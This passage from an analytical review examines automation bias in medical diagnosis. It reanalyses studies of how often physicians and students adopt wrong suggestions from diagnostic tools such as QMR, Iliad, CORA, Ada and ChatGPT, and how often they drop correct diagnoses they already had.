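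They also take the gap between the last two rows as a sign that physicians could partly tell good lists from bad ones. Among physicians who saw the list, 84.1% of diagnoses matched it when it contained the correct answer and 56.1% when it did not, a gap of 28 points. But the gap was slightly larger, at 31 points, among physicians who saw no list. Lists with the correct diagnosis match more answers even when physicians don't see them, because many physicians find that diagnosis themselves. The share won over is better evidence for the researchers' view, at 46% for lists with the correct diagnosis and 27% for lists without it. Some participants said they had sensed when the list was wrong, while others thought it had swayed them when they could not judge.

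The match rates also give a rough idea of how many commission errors were coincidental. If each of a physician's three diagnoses matched the list independently in the eight cases where the list lacked the correct diagnosis, all three would match about 6% of the time without the list and 18% with it. About a third of the commission errors in those cases would therefore have happened even without the list. This is only a rough guess, because a physician's three diagnoses are not independent.

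### A wrong suggestion, shown and hidden

*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) came closer to measuring how often clinicians adopt the leading suggestion. Thirteen Spanish family physicians each held 20 spoken consultations with simulated patients, which a language model played from difficult written cases. A separate program, Medsys AI's clinical assistant, transcribed each conversation and updated a list of possible diagnoses throughout. The researchers showed this list to the physician in 140 consultations, chosen at random, and hid it in the other 120. The program produced suggestions either way, so the consultations with hidden lists can be used to count directly how often physicians agreed with it by coincidence.

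The tool's leading suggestion was wrong in 51 of the consultations with a visible list, and the physician's first diagnosis matched it in 29 of them (56.9%). It was also wrong in 47 of the consultations with a hidden list, and the physician's first diagnosis matched it in 19 of those (40.4%). At that rate, about 21 of the 51 would have matched without any influence from the tool, so about 8 of the 29 matches can be attributed to seeing the list. That is an excess of 16.4 percentage points, and it implies that physicians adopted the wrong suggestion in 28% of the roughly 30 consultations where they would otherwise have made a different first diagnosis.

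The sample is too small to rule out chance. After adjustment for differences between physicians and between cases, the excess is 17.0 points (95% confidence interval −2.7 to +36.8), so the true effect could be zero or about twice the estimate. An earlier version of the paper, *A Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026), reported the effect as statistically significant (odds ratio 1.94, P = .02). The published version reports a slightly higher odds ratio of 2.08, but with a P value of .09, which is not statistically significant.

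Physicians also followed the tool when it was right. Their first diagnosis matched a correct leading suggestion in 73 consultations with a visible list and 47 with a hidden one. If every leading suggestion not counted as wrong was correct, the match rates are 82% (73 of 89) and 64% (47 of 73). The difference of about 18 points is close to the one for wrong suggestions, but fewer diagnoses could change because more already matched without the list. Seeing the list therefore changed an estimated 50% of the diagnoses that would not otherwise have matched, compared with 28% for wrong suggestions. The corresponding shares in Harada and colleagues' data are 46% and 27%. In both studies, seeing the suggestions seems to have changed a larger share of these diagnoses when the suggestions were correct, although neither study set out to test this.

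Cusacovich and colleagues counted a match with any suggestion that the tool rated as highly likely. There could be more than one, so their measure is slightly broader than adoption of the leading suggestion. The hidden lists also depended partly on the physician, because the tool drew its suggestions from a conversation that the physician's questions shaped. A physician who suspects pneumonia, for example, asks about fever and cough. This probably made coincidental agreement more common than it would be with a fixed written case.

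The authors' affiliations include Medsys AI, which makes the assistant and licensed it for the study. A commercial interest is more likely to lead researchers to play down over-reliance than to exaggerate it. As safeguards, the three physicians who judged the diagnoses did not know which lists had been visible, and the authors published their data and code. The reported benefit calls for more caution. The adjusted share of consultations with a correct diagnosis among the physician's first three rose from 62.3% to 74.6% with the assistant, but physicians without it could not look anything up, although they could in a real clinic.

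### Deliberately wrong advice

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on language models, which covered how to evaluate their output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult conventional references and recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o). For half of the physicians, the researchers put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases, while the other half had unaltered recommendations.

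Physicians with the unaltered recommendations averaged 84.9% on a score that covered their diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the next steps. Those whose recommendations contained errors averaged 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14.0 points (confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). For the leading diagnosis alone, the averages were 90.5% and 76.1%, and the adjusted difference was 18.3 points.

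These averages probably understate the effect of an error, because only three of the second group's six cases contained one. If the second group did as well as the first on the three unaltered cases, its average for the leading diagnosis on the other three was about 62%, nearly 29 points below the first group's. The averages also include physicians who never saw the errors, since only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

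AEA RCT Registry's *Trust or Verify?* (2025) planned for two groups, both with access to ChatGPT, so the trial compares wrong advice with correct advice and has no group working without the model. The gap between the groups therefore combines the harm from wrong advice with the benefit from correct advice. If physicians on their own would have scored 80% for the leading diagnosis on the three altered cases, wrong advice lowered their score by 18 points and correct advice would have added 10. If they would have scored only 62% on their own, wrong advice did no harm, and the whole gap is help that the group given wrong advice missed.

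KAUST's talk abstract *Can AI Make Physicians Better at Diagnosis?* (2026) wrongly describes the trial's 14-point drop as "relative to unassisted physicians", since the trial had no unassisted group.

The scores do not measure how often physicians adopted the tool's leading suggestion either. According to the trial record that Syfrah (2025) reproduces, physicians earned 18 points for the most accurate leading diagnosis and 9 for a reasonable one. A physician who rejected the planted error but reached a different wrong diagnosis could therefore lose as many points as one who copied it.

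Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, gave 111 novice medical students either misleading AI explanations, correct ones or no advice. Misleading explanations lowered accuracy compared with no explanation, and correct ones did not significantly raise it. This makes it more plausible that at least part of the gap in Qazi and colleagues' trial was harm, though novices have less knowledge than practising physicians for spotting errors.

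### Whether the source of the error matters

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu dispute that Qazi and colleagues' physicians showed automation bias. They argue that any inaccurate information would have lowered the physicians' scores. If a trusted colleague had made the same mistakes, the scores might have fallen just as far, and no one would have attributed the drop to automation.

In *Do as AI say* (2021), Gaube, Suresh and colleagues showed eight chest X-rays to 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine, with accurate diagnostic advice for six X-rays and inaccurate advice for two. Human experts had prepared all of the advice, but the researchers told some participants that it came from an AI system and others that it came from an experienced radiologist. Radiologists did 40% better with accurate advice than with inaccurate advice, and the other physicians did 38% better.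 Radiologists rated the advice as poorer when they believed that an AI had produced it, but the label made no significant difference to accuracy in either group.

Inaccurate advice had a particularly large effect on readings of two X-rays with abnormalities in places that readers often miss, behind the heart and at the tops of the lungs. This also fits the objection, because it suggests that advice from any source misleads people most where they are least able to check it.

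Like Qazi and colleagues, Gaube and colleagues had no group without advice. They call physicians "susceptible" if they got both cases with inaccurate advice wrong, as 28% of the radiologists and 42% of the other physicians did. Some of these physicians would have misread the same X-rays without advice, so the percentages are not adoption rates. The experiment is more useful for comparing the two labels, because the difficulty of the X-rays affects both equally.

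Research on physicians' trust in the source gives the objection some further support. If automation bias comes from learning that a source is reliable, people should accept more wrong suggestions after a run of correct ones. Van den Berge, Mamede and colleagues (2012) tested this on residents in *Consistency in diagnostic suggestions does not influence the tendency to accept them*, and found that those who had just seen a series of correct suggestions accepted no more wrong ones than those who had not.

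However, the label did matter in a later experiment, *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, which reused Gaube and colleagues' materials but gave only correct advice. Physicians were more accurate when the label attributed the advice to an AI. If the AI label made them readier to accept correct advice, it might do the same for wrong advice, although the earlier experiment did not detect such an effect.

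Wrong information does not always lower accuracy. In *Does a suggested diagnosis in a general practitioners' referral question impact diagnostic reasoning*, Staal, Speelman and colleagues (2022) gave Dutch medical interns six referral letters. Two letters suggested the correct diagnosis, two a plausible wrong one and two none. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average accuracy of the 39 interns in the main analysis was 0.57 with a correct suggestion, 0.51 with a wrong one and 0.46 with none, but these differences were not statistically significant. The interns listed fewer diagnoses with a wrong suggestion than with none, at an average of 1.42 compared with 1.85.

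One of the six cases shows why the group without a suggestion was necessary. The patient had a twisted ovary, and the misleading letter suggested appendicitis. Only 2 of the 15 interns who read that letter found the correct diagnosis, but only 2 of the 12 interns whose letter suggested nothing found it either. Without the second group, the low success rate would have looked like an effect of the misleading suggestion.

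Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu are probably right that Qazi and colleagues' result is not specific to automation. The trial had no human source for comparison, and the closest experiment that included one found no significant difference. This dispute is about what causes the errors, and it gives no reason to think that a diagnostic tool's wrong suggestions are harmless. Teng and colleagues' result suggests they do harm. To settle whether the effect is specific to automation, researchers could give one group of physicians a wrong differential under ChatGPT's name, a second group the same differential under a colleague's name, and a third group no differential, then count how many in each group name the planted disease.

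### Any entry or the first entry

The studies differ in which of the physician's answers they counted, and in which of the tool's suggestions they compared them with.

| Study | Physician's answer | Tool's output | Comparison without advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harada and colleagues, commission errors | All diagnoses, if every one was wrong | Any of ten entries | Not reported |
| Harada and colleagues, second analysis | Each diagnosis | Any of ten entries | Yes |
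| Cusacovich and colleagues | First diagnosis | Suggestions rated highly likely | Yes |
| Qazi and colleagues | Score, not matches | The advice as a whole | No |
| Gaube and colleagues | Final diagnosis, right or wrong | A single piece of advice | No |

Only Cusacovich and colleagues come close to measuring how often clinicians adopt the first-listed suggestion, and even they may have counted more than one suggestion per case. They found an excess of 16.4 points for wrong suggestions, close to the 16.2 points Harada and colleagues found in cases where the list lacked the correct diagnosis. The two figures measure different things, so their similarity is not a replication. In Harada and colleagues' Japanese trial, all three of a physician's diagnoses could match the tool's list even if the physician ignored its first entry every time. That first entry was correct in only 4 of the 16 cases,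 so a physician who always adopted it would have scored 25% on that diagnosis alone.

The results also don't carry over from a single suggestion to a list, since a list of ten at least shows the reader nine alternatives. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which inexperienced readers' accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% when the one suggestion they saw was wrong.

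Harada and colleagues' data could yield a better estimate. Physicians with and without the tool's list read the same 16 cases, so a researcher could count how many in each group named the first entry, then repeat the count for each lower entry. Subtracting the rate in the group without the list would remove coincidental agreement at every rank. The first entry might still show a larger excess because it fits the patient better and is more convincing once a physician has thought of it. Only a trial that randomises rank could separate the effect of this better fit from the effect of position.

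## How often clinicians drop a correct diagnosis they already had

A wrong suggestion does the most damage when it leads a clinician to drop a correct diagnosis. Before-and-after studies can count how often this happens, and the main one for ranked lists is the trial of Iliad and QMR by Friedman and colleagues.

### Gains and losses with Iliad and QMR

The trial ran from 1995 to 1998 at three American academic medical centres, none of which had helped to develop either program. Each centre supplied 24 faculty physicians, 24 senior residents and 24 fourth-year medical students. Half of each group used Iliad and half used QMR. After some training, every participant worked through nine of 36 hard cases based on real patients. They wrote an ordered list of possible diagnoses for each case, first unaided and then with the program. The aided stage took about 22 minutes per case, compared with 8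 for the unaided stage, according to *Assessment of the potential impact of a reminder system*.

Friedman and colleagues lost one participant's data, which left 215 people and 1,935 attempts at a case. The correct diagnosis appeared somewhere on the participant's list in 764 attempts before the consultation and 879 after it.

| | On the second list | Not on the second list | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
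| Correct diagnosis on the first list | 647 | 117 | 764 |
| Correct diagnosis not on the first list | 232 | 939 | 1,171 |
| Total | 879 | 1,056 | 1,935 |

Participants dropped a correct diagnosis in 117 attempts (6.0% of the total) and gained one in 232 (12.0%), for a net improvement of 115.

Those percentages are the right ones for judging the overall effect on patients like these, but they understate how readily participants dropped a correct diagnosis, because they include the many cases where the first list had no correct diagnosis to drop. Participants dropped 15.3% of the correct diagnoses they held (117 of 764) and gained 19.8% of those they were missing (232 of 1,171). Measured this way, the ratio of gains to losses falls from two to one to about four to three. Most of the apparent advantage of gains over losses came from the difficulty of the cases, which left participants with more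 correct diagnoses to gain than to lose.

A program that leads clinicians to gain more correct diagnoses than they lose on hard cases may not do so on easier ones. Suppose clinicians start with the correct diagnosis in 70 cases out of 100, and the same two rates apply. They drop about 11 correct diagnoses and gain about 6, so the program makes them less accurate. Gains and losses are equal when starting accuracy is about 56%. In practice the rates would probably change too, since clinicians are likely to hold on to an easy diagnosis more firmly and the program is more likely to list it.

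Students benefited more than residents and faculty, and QMR users benefited more than Iliad users. The score for the quality of the whole list of diagnoses improved by 0.45 standard deviations with QMR and 0.20 with Iliad. These are net effects, so a group with a larger gain may still have dropped as many correct diagnoses as the others.

Friedman and colleagues counted a diagnosis as dropped only if the participant removed it from the list. Moving the correct disease from first place to last did not count, although that change might well have harmed a patient. In that respect, 15.3% is a low estimate of how often the consultation weakened a correct opinion.

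Friedman and colleagues' figure also doesn't measure how often participants gave in to bad advice. *Automated Contouring and Planning in Radiation Therapy*, a later review, describes a study in which clinicians abandoned correct decisions in 6% of cases to follow a diagnostic system's erroneous advice. If that 6% is Friedman and colleagues' figure, as seems likely, the description goes beyond the data. In some of the 117 lists, participants may have replaced the correct diagnosis with one of the program's wrong suggestions. In others, they may have replaced it with a new idea of their own, or dropped it even though the program listed it. To tell these cases apart, a study has to record what the tool suggested each time a clinician changed an answer.

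### Drops after a single answer

Chanda and colleagues recorded how often physicians dropped a correct answer. In their study, 46 physicians in dermatology from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. After each question, they saw the answer chosen by CORA, a system in which a language model searches guidelines and a textbook and cites the passages it used. The physicians rated whether each passage supported CORA's answer and could then change their own. CORA gives one answer rather than a ranked list, so the study is closer to a test of the top suggestion alone.

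Across 736 decisions, the 46 physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% with CORA. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 correct ones to wrong ones. Only one physician did worse overall with CORA.

The table lists these counts alongside those from Friedman and colleagues' trial and from the Isabel study, in which British paediatricians and medical students made 751 attempts at simulated cases.

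| Study | Correct at first | Of these, dropped | Not correct at first | Of these, gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friedman and colleagues (Iliad, QMR) | 764 | 117 (15.3%) | 1,171 | 232 (19.8%) |
| *Assessment of the potential impact of a reminder system* (Isabel) | 507 | 0 | 244 | 54 (22.1%) |
| Chanda and colleagues (CORA) | 521 | 23 (4.4%) | 215 | 110 (51.2%) |

The 4.4% drop rate in Chanda and colleagues' study understates how often physicians abandoned a correct answer when the advice was wrong, because CORA seldom contradicted a correct answer. It agreed with 473 of their 521 correct first answers and contradicted 48. The physicians kept 31 of those 48, a resistance rate of 64.6%, and abandoned 17, or about 35%, which is eight times the overall drop rate. Their adoption rate was almost the same as their resistance rate, at 64.3% (110 of 171).

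In the other six of the 23 dropped answers, CORA had agreed with the physician, so something other than contradictory advice must have changed the physician's mind, perhaps a cited passage or second thoughts. This was rare, at six in 473, or 1.3%. In the 44 decisions where the physician and CORA were both wrong at first, no physician ended up with the correct answer. All 110 corrections came when CORA had the correct answer.

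Even the 17 answers lost to wrong advice are not clear evidence that the physicians trusted CORA too much. CORA was right in 87.5% of the decisions. If the physicians had always accepted its answer, they would have lost all 48 correct answers that it contradicted but gained all 171 available corrections, and their accuracy would have been about five points higher.

### When a citation seems to support the wrong answer

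When CORA was wrong, whether physicians kept their own correct answer depended heavily on what they thought of CORA's citations. They kept it in 23 of 25 decisions (92%) when they judged that none of the citations supported CORA's answer, but in only 8 of 23 (35%) when they judged that at least one did. The second group therefore accounted for 15 of the 17 correct answers lost to wrong advice.

The percentages are rough because they come from so few decisions. The 95% confidence intervals are 79% to 100% without perceived support and 17% to 53% with it. Since they don't overlap, chance is unlikely to explain the whole difference, but the true difference could be much smaller than 57 points.

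Perceived support also made physicians more willing to accept correct advice. They adopted it in 93 of 121 decisions (77%) when they saw support and in 17 of 50 (34%) when they did not. This was reasonable because support was a useful clue to whether CORA was right. Among decisions in which only the physician or only CORA was right, CORA was right 84% of the time when the physician saw support and 67% of the time otherwise. Relying on supported answers led physicians to correct 93 wrong answers and drop 15 correct ones. When they saw no support, they resisted wrong advice 92% of the time but also turned down 33 of the 50 correct answers.

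However, they seem to have been less able to tell whether CORA's answer was right when they believed that a source backed it. The adoption and resistance rates add up to 126% without perceived support and 112% with it, where 100% would mean that they switched indiscriminately.

Chanda and colleagues did not assign the citations at random, so the citations may not be what changed the physicians' minds. The physicians rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, and those already inclined to accept it may have read the evidence generously, despite instructions to rate support separately from correctness. Uncertainty could also explain the pattern, because a physician who knows little about a rash is more likely to find a passage convincing and more likely to switch diagnoses regardless of what the passage contains. Chanda and colleagues propose an experiment that would settle this by pairing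 correct and incorrect answers with passages that support them, contradict them or only concern the same topic, and with no passages.

### How a list can push out a correct diagnosis

The most obvious reason to drop a diagnosis is a persuasive alternative, and a citation is only one way to make an alternative persuasive. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a 2025 radiography study, participants interpreted images alone, then saw the AI's verdict and a heatmap highlighting parts of the image. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong (9.6 for students). The declines are net, so participants must have dropped correct answers in at least that share of cases with wrong feedback, and in more if anyone also corrected a wrong answer.

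A ranked list can also count against a diagnosis by leaving it out, even if it offers no better one. If a program covering hundreds of diseases doesn't list pulmonary embolism, a clinician may reasonably consider it less likely. Suppose the clinician puts the chance of embolism at 60%, and the program lists embolism for 70% of patients who have it and 20% of similar patients who don't. The program then omits it for 30% of patients who have it and 80% of those who don't, so an omission lowers the odds from 3:2 to about 0.56:1, and the probability from 60% to 36%. The clinician should be less confident but keep embolism on the differential, because the omission is only moderate evidence against it.

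A disease's absence from the program's list is sometimes no evidence against it. QMR could not list a disease outside the 623 it covered, however well the disease fitted the patient. A user who doesn't know which diseases the program covers can't tell whether a missing disease is unlikely or the program has no information about it.

The answer sheet can also cause clinicians to drop a correct diagnosis. Suppose a form has room for five diagnoses, and the clinician has filled it, with the correct one, embolism, in fifth place. The program then suggests two more diseases that seem worth considering, so the clinician removes two of the original five, including embolism. The researchers record a dropped diagnosis, although the clinician may still think embolism quite possible and would test for it. Some of the harm in such a study comes from the form rather than the tool, although limited time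 and money for tests can have a similar effect in a clinic.

In the Isabel study, participants typed their diagnoses into a text box. After seeing Isabel's suggestions, they could add to the list or delete from it, but they didn't have to delete one diagnosis to add another. The average list grew from 3.9 diagnoses to 5.7, and nobody deleted the diagnosis that an expert panel judged most likely. At Friedman and colleagues' rate, participants would have dropped it about 78 times. However, the number of irrelevant diagnoses also doubled, from 0.7 to 1.4 per case.

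Other features of the Isabel study also made participants unlikely to drop a correct diagnosis. They edited an existing list, so a diagnosis stayed on it unless they removed it, whereas users of Iliad and QMR produced a second list. The website hid the case description after participants submitted their first answers so that they could not reread it. They typically spent only a minute on the suggestions, and Isabel did not rank them, so no single alternative stood out. Participants did delete other things, removing 64 important tests from their plans in 44 of the attempts. The studies differ in so many ways that it is impossible to tell which difference kept participants from dropping correct diagnoses.

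Letting clinicians list more diagnoses would not prevent every loss of a correct one, because some tools lead clinicians to shorten their lists. In *Evidence-based decision support for pediatric rheumatology reduces diagnostic errors*, 26 clinicians each diagnosed eight cases, and the share of lists without the correct diagnosis fell from 28% to 15% after they used the software. Their lists also became shorter, even in cases where they had the correct diagnosis both before and after. Shortening a list is useful when the clinician removes wrong diagnoses, but it can also remove a correct one that the clinician did not think very likely.

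These risks are greater for clinicians who are right but unsure. In *You think the diagnosis is correct*, published in Today's Hospitalist, Friedman points out that physicians sometimes ask for help because they wrongly believe they are mistaken. The advice may then "undo an assessment that is actually correct". If clinicians consult a tool only when in doubt, many of its users will be in this position.

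### Second thoughts without a tool

A clinician who diagnoses the same hard case twice may give different answers even without a tool, because different possibilities come to mind or a finding that seemed minor now seems important. If this inconsistency leaves average accuracy unchanged, it must produce as many gained correct diagnoses as dropped ones. So if it explained all 117 drops in Friedman and colleagues' trial, it would also explain about 117 of the 232 gains. The tool would then have caused none of the drops, and the net gain of 115 would remain.

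A second look at a case could itself improve accuracy, so part of the net gain might not come from the tool. Mamede, Hautz and colleagues tested this in *Think Twice* with 167 physicians who had just sat the 2018 Swiss certification exam in internal medicine. For each of eight difficult written cases, the physicians gave the most likely diagnosis as quickly as they could without sacrificing accuracy. They then saw the same case again and gave a final diagnosis. One group received no further instructions. The others first wrote down findings that supported their initial diagnosis, findings that contradicted it, or both.

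On a scale from 0 to 1, with half a point for a partly correct answer, the average score rose from 0.22 to 0.26. The group with no instructions went from 0.21 to 0.23, and the differences between groups were not statistically significant. The second look took less than two minutes on average. Participants in the Iliad and QMR trial improved by 5.9 percentage points after spending another 22 minutes on the case. The two gains aren't directly comparable, because Mamede and colleagues scored a single diagnosis while Friedman and colleagues searched a whole list, and because a hurried first answer leaves more to correct. Still, some of the improvement with Iliad and QMR may have come from the extra time.

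Lambe, Hevey and Kelly (2018), in *Guided Reflection Interventions Show No Effect on Diagnostic Accuracy in Medical Students*, counted how often students corrected a wrong diagnosis and how often they dropped a correct one, which the average scores in *Think Twice* do not show. The cases came from a bank that Friedman and others had compiled at the University of Michigan. Some students gave only their first impression. Others gave a first impression, proposed either two or six alternatives, wrote down the evidence for and against each diagnosis, and then made a final choice. This second group changed 30 diagnoses from wrong to right and 40 from right to wrong. About 47% of their first diagnoses had been correct, so they abandoned roughly a fifth of the correct ones even though they had no tool to mislead them.

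A fifth is more than the 15.3% in Friedman and colleagues' trial, but the counting rules differ. Lambe and colleagues counted a correct diagnosis as abandoned when it was no longer the student's final choice, even if it was still among the alternatives. Under Friedman and colleagues' rule, many of those 40 students would count as having kept it. The exercise also did more than give students a second look at the case, because it required them to think of alternatives to their own diagnosis, much as a ranked list supplies them. It does show that alternatives can lead people to abandon a correct diagnosis even when no computer has suggested them.

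In *Correlates of Diagnostic Accuracy in Patients with Nonspecific Complaints*, Hertwig, Meier and colleagues (2013) had 20 physicians diagnose the same patient histories twice without aid, about four weeks apart. Their accuracy scores on the two occasions had a correlation of 0.61, where 1 would be perfect agreement in relative performance. Hertwig and colleagues reasonably take this as evidence that accuracy is not just luck, but many individual answers could still have changed. More can also change in four weeks than in the few minutes between two answers in a typical trial.

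In *Influences of early diagnostic suggestions on clinical reasoning*, family physicians who saw no suggestions changed their initial diagnosis in 19% of cases, compared with 15% for those who saw suggestions early. Both groups requested more information about the patient before giving a final diagnosis, so many of these changes were probably sensible.

The trial of Iliad and QMR needed a third group, in which participants wrote a first list, spent another 22 minutes on the same case without a program, and then wrote a second list on the same form. Subtracting that group's drop rate from the 15.3% among participants who used a program would show how much of the loss the programs caused. If the third group had dropped 5% of its correct diagnoses, inconsistency would account for about 38 of the 117 losses and the programs for the other 79. If it had dropped 15%, the programs would have caused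 almost none. Chanda and colleagues had no such group either, and they acknowledge that their design cannot separate CORA's effect from that of reconsideration in general.

The existing baselines are too far apart to show how often clinicians would drop a correct diagnosis on a second look alone. Chanda and colleagues' physicians abandoned only 1.3% of their correct answers when CORA agreed with them, but that agreement gave them good reason to keep those answers. The students who abandoned about a fifth had been told to look for alternatives. The rate with neither reassurance nor prompting is probably somewhere between the two, so the programs could account for anywhere from very few to nearly all of the 117 dropped diagnoses.

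## Correct diagnoses that are low on the list or missing from it

A clinician may drop a correct diagnosis, or never find it, because the tool ranked it low or left it out. A clinician may also pay no attention to a correct diagnosis that the tool ranked near the top. To tell these failures apart, researchers need to know whether and where the correct diagnosis appeared on the list each clinician saw.

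### What QMR's users had on the screen

In *Effects of a decision support system on physicians' diagnostic performance* (Berner, Maisiak and Cobbs, 1999), 108 physicians, mostly internists and family doctors, used QMR to diagnose written cases. They did better on the easier cases and on those where QMR could supply better information, and they were more likely to choose the correct diagnosis when QMR displayed it. They could use a helpful suggestion even when it appeared among irrelevant ones. Berner and colleagues concluded that QMR had reminded physicians of the correct diagnoses.

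The study had no group without QMR, however, so some of this agreement may have been coincidental. Sorting the cases by difficulty only partly solves this problem.

In *Clinician performance and prominence of diagnoses displayed by a clinical diagnostic decision support system* (2003), Berner, Maisiak and colleagues recorded what was on the screen. Seventy internal medicine residents had two to four hours of training on QMR and two months' access to it, and then each diagnosed four difficult written cases. For each case, they listed possible diagnoses, used QMR however they liked, revised the list and saved the last QMR screen. Eight screens were mistakenly not saved, leaving 272 of the 280 attempts. The researchers noted the rank of the correct diagnosis on each screen, grouped the ranks in fives and treated the first ten places as prominent.

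All the correct diagnoses were in QMR's database, and a resident who made the best possible use of the program would have found each one among its first 20 suggestions. If a correct diagnosis was missing from those 20, it was because of how the resident had used QMR. Residents could list up to 20 diagnoses themselves, so they seldom needed to delete one to add another.

Residents' changes of mind were related to whether the correct diagnosis was among the first ten on the screen. Random second thoughts shouldn't depend on what the program displays, so they probably don't fully explain the dropped diagnoses. But residents also held strongly to their initial diagnoses, which Berner and colleagues describe as anchoring. This need not be a bias, since keeping one's own diagnosis can be sensible when most of the program's suggestions are wrong.

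Comparing the first ten places with everything else also can't show how much a low rank matters, because it groups a correct diagnosis in twelfth place, which can still remind a resident of the disease, with one that is missing from the list. The saved screen was also only the last one the resident looked at, and an earlier screen may have prompted the change.

### Why a high rank and a correct answer go together

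Residents who already had the correct diagnosis in mind were more likely to get QMR to display it prominently. QMR works from the findings its user enters. A resident who suspects lupus will enter the rash and the protein in the urine, and those findings move lupus up the list. Lupus then ranks high partly because the resident already suspected it, and a study that ignores this will overestimate the rank's effect on the resident's diagnosis.

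An invented set of 100 attempts shows how large the illusion can be. Half of the residents have the correct diagnosis on their first list, and 90% of them keep it. The other half don't have it, and 20% of them add it. These percentages are the same wherever QMR ranks the diagnosis, so rank has no effect.

| Correct diagnosis on first list? | QMR's rank for it | Attempts | Correct at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
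| Yes | First ten | 40 | 36 (90%) |
| Yes | Lower or absent | 10 | 9 (90%) |
| No | First ten | 15 | 3 (20%) |
| No | Lower or absent | 35 | 7 (20%) |
| Both groups together | First ten | 55 | 39 (71%) |
| Both groups together | Lower or absent | 45 | 16 (36%) |

In the last two rows, ranking the correct diagnosis prominently seems to double the chance of a correct final list. Berner and colleagues recorded the residents' first lists, so they could compare residents who started from the same position. In this example, that comparison would show whether the ranking really had this effect.

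In practice, it would solve only part of the problem, because a before-and-after record can't capture half-formed suspicions. Suppose that 20 of the 50 residents without the correct diagnosis suspect the right kind of disease. Ten of them get the correct diagnosis into QMR's first ten and ten don't, and five in each group recognise it. Of the other 30, only five get it into the first ten, and none recognise it at any rank. Overall, 5 of the 15 residents with the diagnosis in the first ten recognise it (33%), compared with 5 of the 35 without it there (14%), even though rank has no effect on whether a resident recognises it.

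The case itself can create a similar link. When a finding strongly suggests one disease, QMR gives that disease many points, and the same finding helps convince the resident. Only assigning the ranks at random would rule out all these explanations, but the residents in Berner and colleagues' study produced the ranks themselves.

### A wrong first suggestion from a symptom checker

A comparison group without the tool at least shows what users would have diagnosed on their own. In *Accuracy and usability of a diagnostic decision support system in the diagnosis*, Knitza, Tascilar and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned 102 medical students in Germany to diagnose three written cases with or without Ada, an app that asks about symptoms and suggests up to five diseases, each with a probability. Ada's maker had no part in the trial. The students read only the patient's history, without examination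 or laboratory results, and ranked up to five diagnoses.

The correct diagnoses were rheumatoid arthritis, lupus, and granulomatosis with polyangiitis, an inflammation of the blood vessels that often affects the sinuses and lungs. Each pair of numbers in the table shows how many of 51 lists had the correct diagnosis first and how many had it anywhere.

| Correct diagnosis | Ada's own lists | Students with Ada | Students without Ada |
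|---|---|---|---|
| Granulomatosis with polyangiitis | 15 / 22 | 24 / 28 | 19 / 21 |
| Rheumatoid arthritis | 26 / 50 | 43 / 51 | 45 / 49 |
| Lupus | 2 / 26 | 10 / 26 | 18 / 30 |

Over the three cases, the Ada app made little difference. Students who used it put the correct diagnosis first 77 times and listed it 105 times, compared with 82 and 100 times for students without it. The odds of listing it were 1.27 times as high with Ada, but the confidence interval of 0.75 to 2.16 includes both a clear benefit and some harm. Students with Ada also took about seven minutes longer per case.

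Ada did worst on the lupus case, including lupus in about half of its lists but putting it first in only 4%. Students put lupus first in 20% of their lists with Ada and 35% without. Ada's wrong top suggestions may have pushed lupus down the students' own lists, but with so few students the difference could be due to chance (the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1 percentage point in Ada's favour to 33 points against). In the granulomatosis case, the students with Ada did better.

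Knitza and colleagues also counted how often students accepted a correct first suggestion. Subtracting those students from the totals shows what happened when Ada's first suggestion was wrong.

| Correct diagnosis | Students right when Ada's first suggestion was right | Students right when it was wrong | Students right without Ada |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granulomatosis with polyangiitis | 15 of 15 | 9 of 36 (25%) | 19 of 51 (37%) |
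| Rheumatoid arthritis | 25 of 26 | 18 of 25 (72%) | 45 of 51 (88%) |
| Lupus | 1 of 2 | 9 of 49 (18%) | 18 of 51 (35%) |

In all three cases, when Ada's first suggestion was wrong, students put the correct diagnosis first less often than the unaided group did. If Ada's users had matched the unaided group's success rate in each case, about 29 of the 43 students with a correct first suggestion would have put the correct diagnosis first, and 41 did. Among the 110 attempts with a wrong first suggestion, about 53 would have put it first, and 36 did. Ada's suggestions therefore appear to have added about 12 correct first diagnoses and prevented about 17, a net loss of about five.

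Of these figures, only the net result rests on random assignment. Ada's first suggestion depended on what the student entered, and students who understood the case may have entered more useful symptoms. If so, splitting the results by whether that suggestion was correct overstates both the gain from correct suggestions and the loss from wrong ones, because stronger students received more of the correct suggestions and weaker students more of the wrong ones.

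The students' answers to Ada varied. Reports of what they entered survive for 34 of the 51 Ada users. The lupus patient had a rash on the face, a well-known sign of the disease, but only 11 of the 34 entered it. In the granulomatosis case, none of them entered the coughed-up blood, the sinusitis or the ear infections. Ada listed that disease for fewer than half of the students, and some of the time it presumably missed the disease because it lacked information, not because its ranking was faulty. Yet in all three cases, Ada didn't rank the correct diagnosis noticeably higher for students who entered a larger share of the symptoms. These reports therefore don't show the simplest form of the confounding, in which thorough users get better lists. One decisive symptom may matter more than the number entered, and 34 reports are too few to settle the question.

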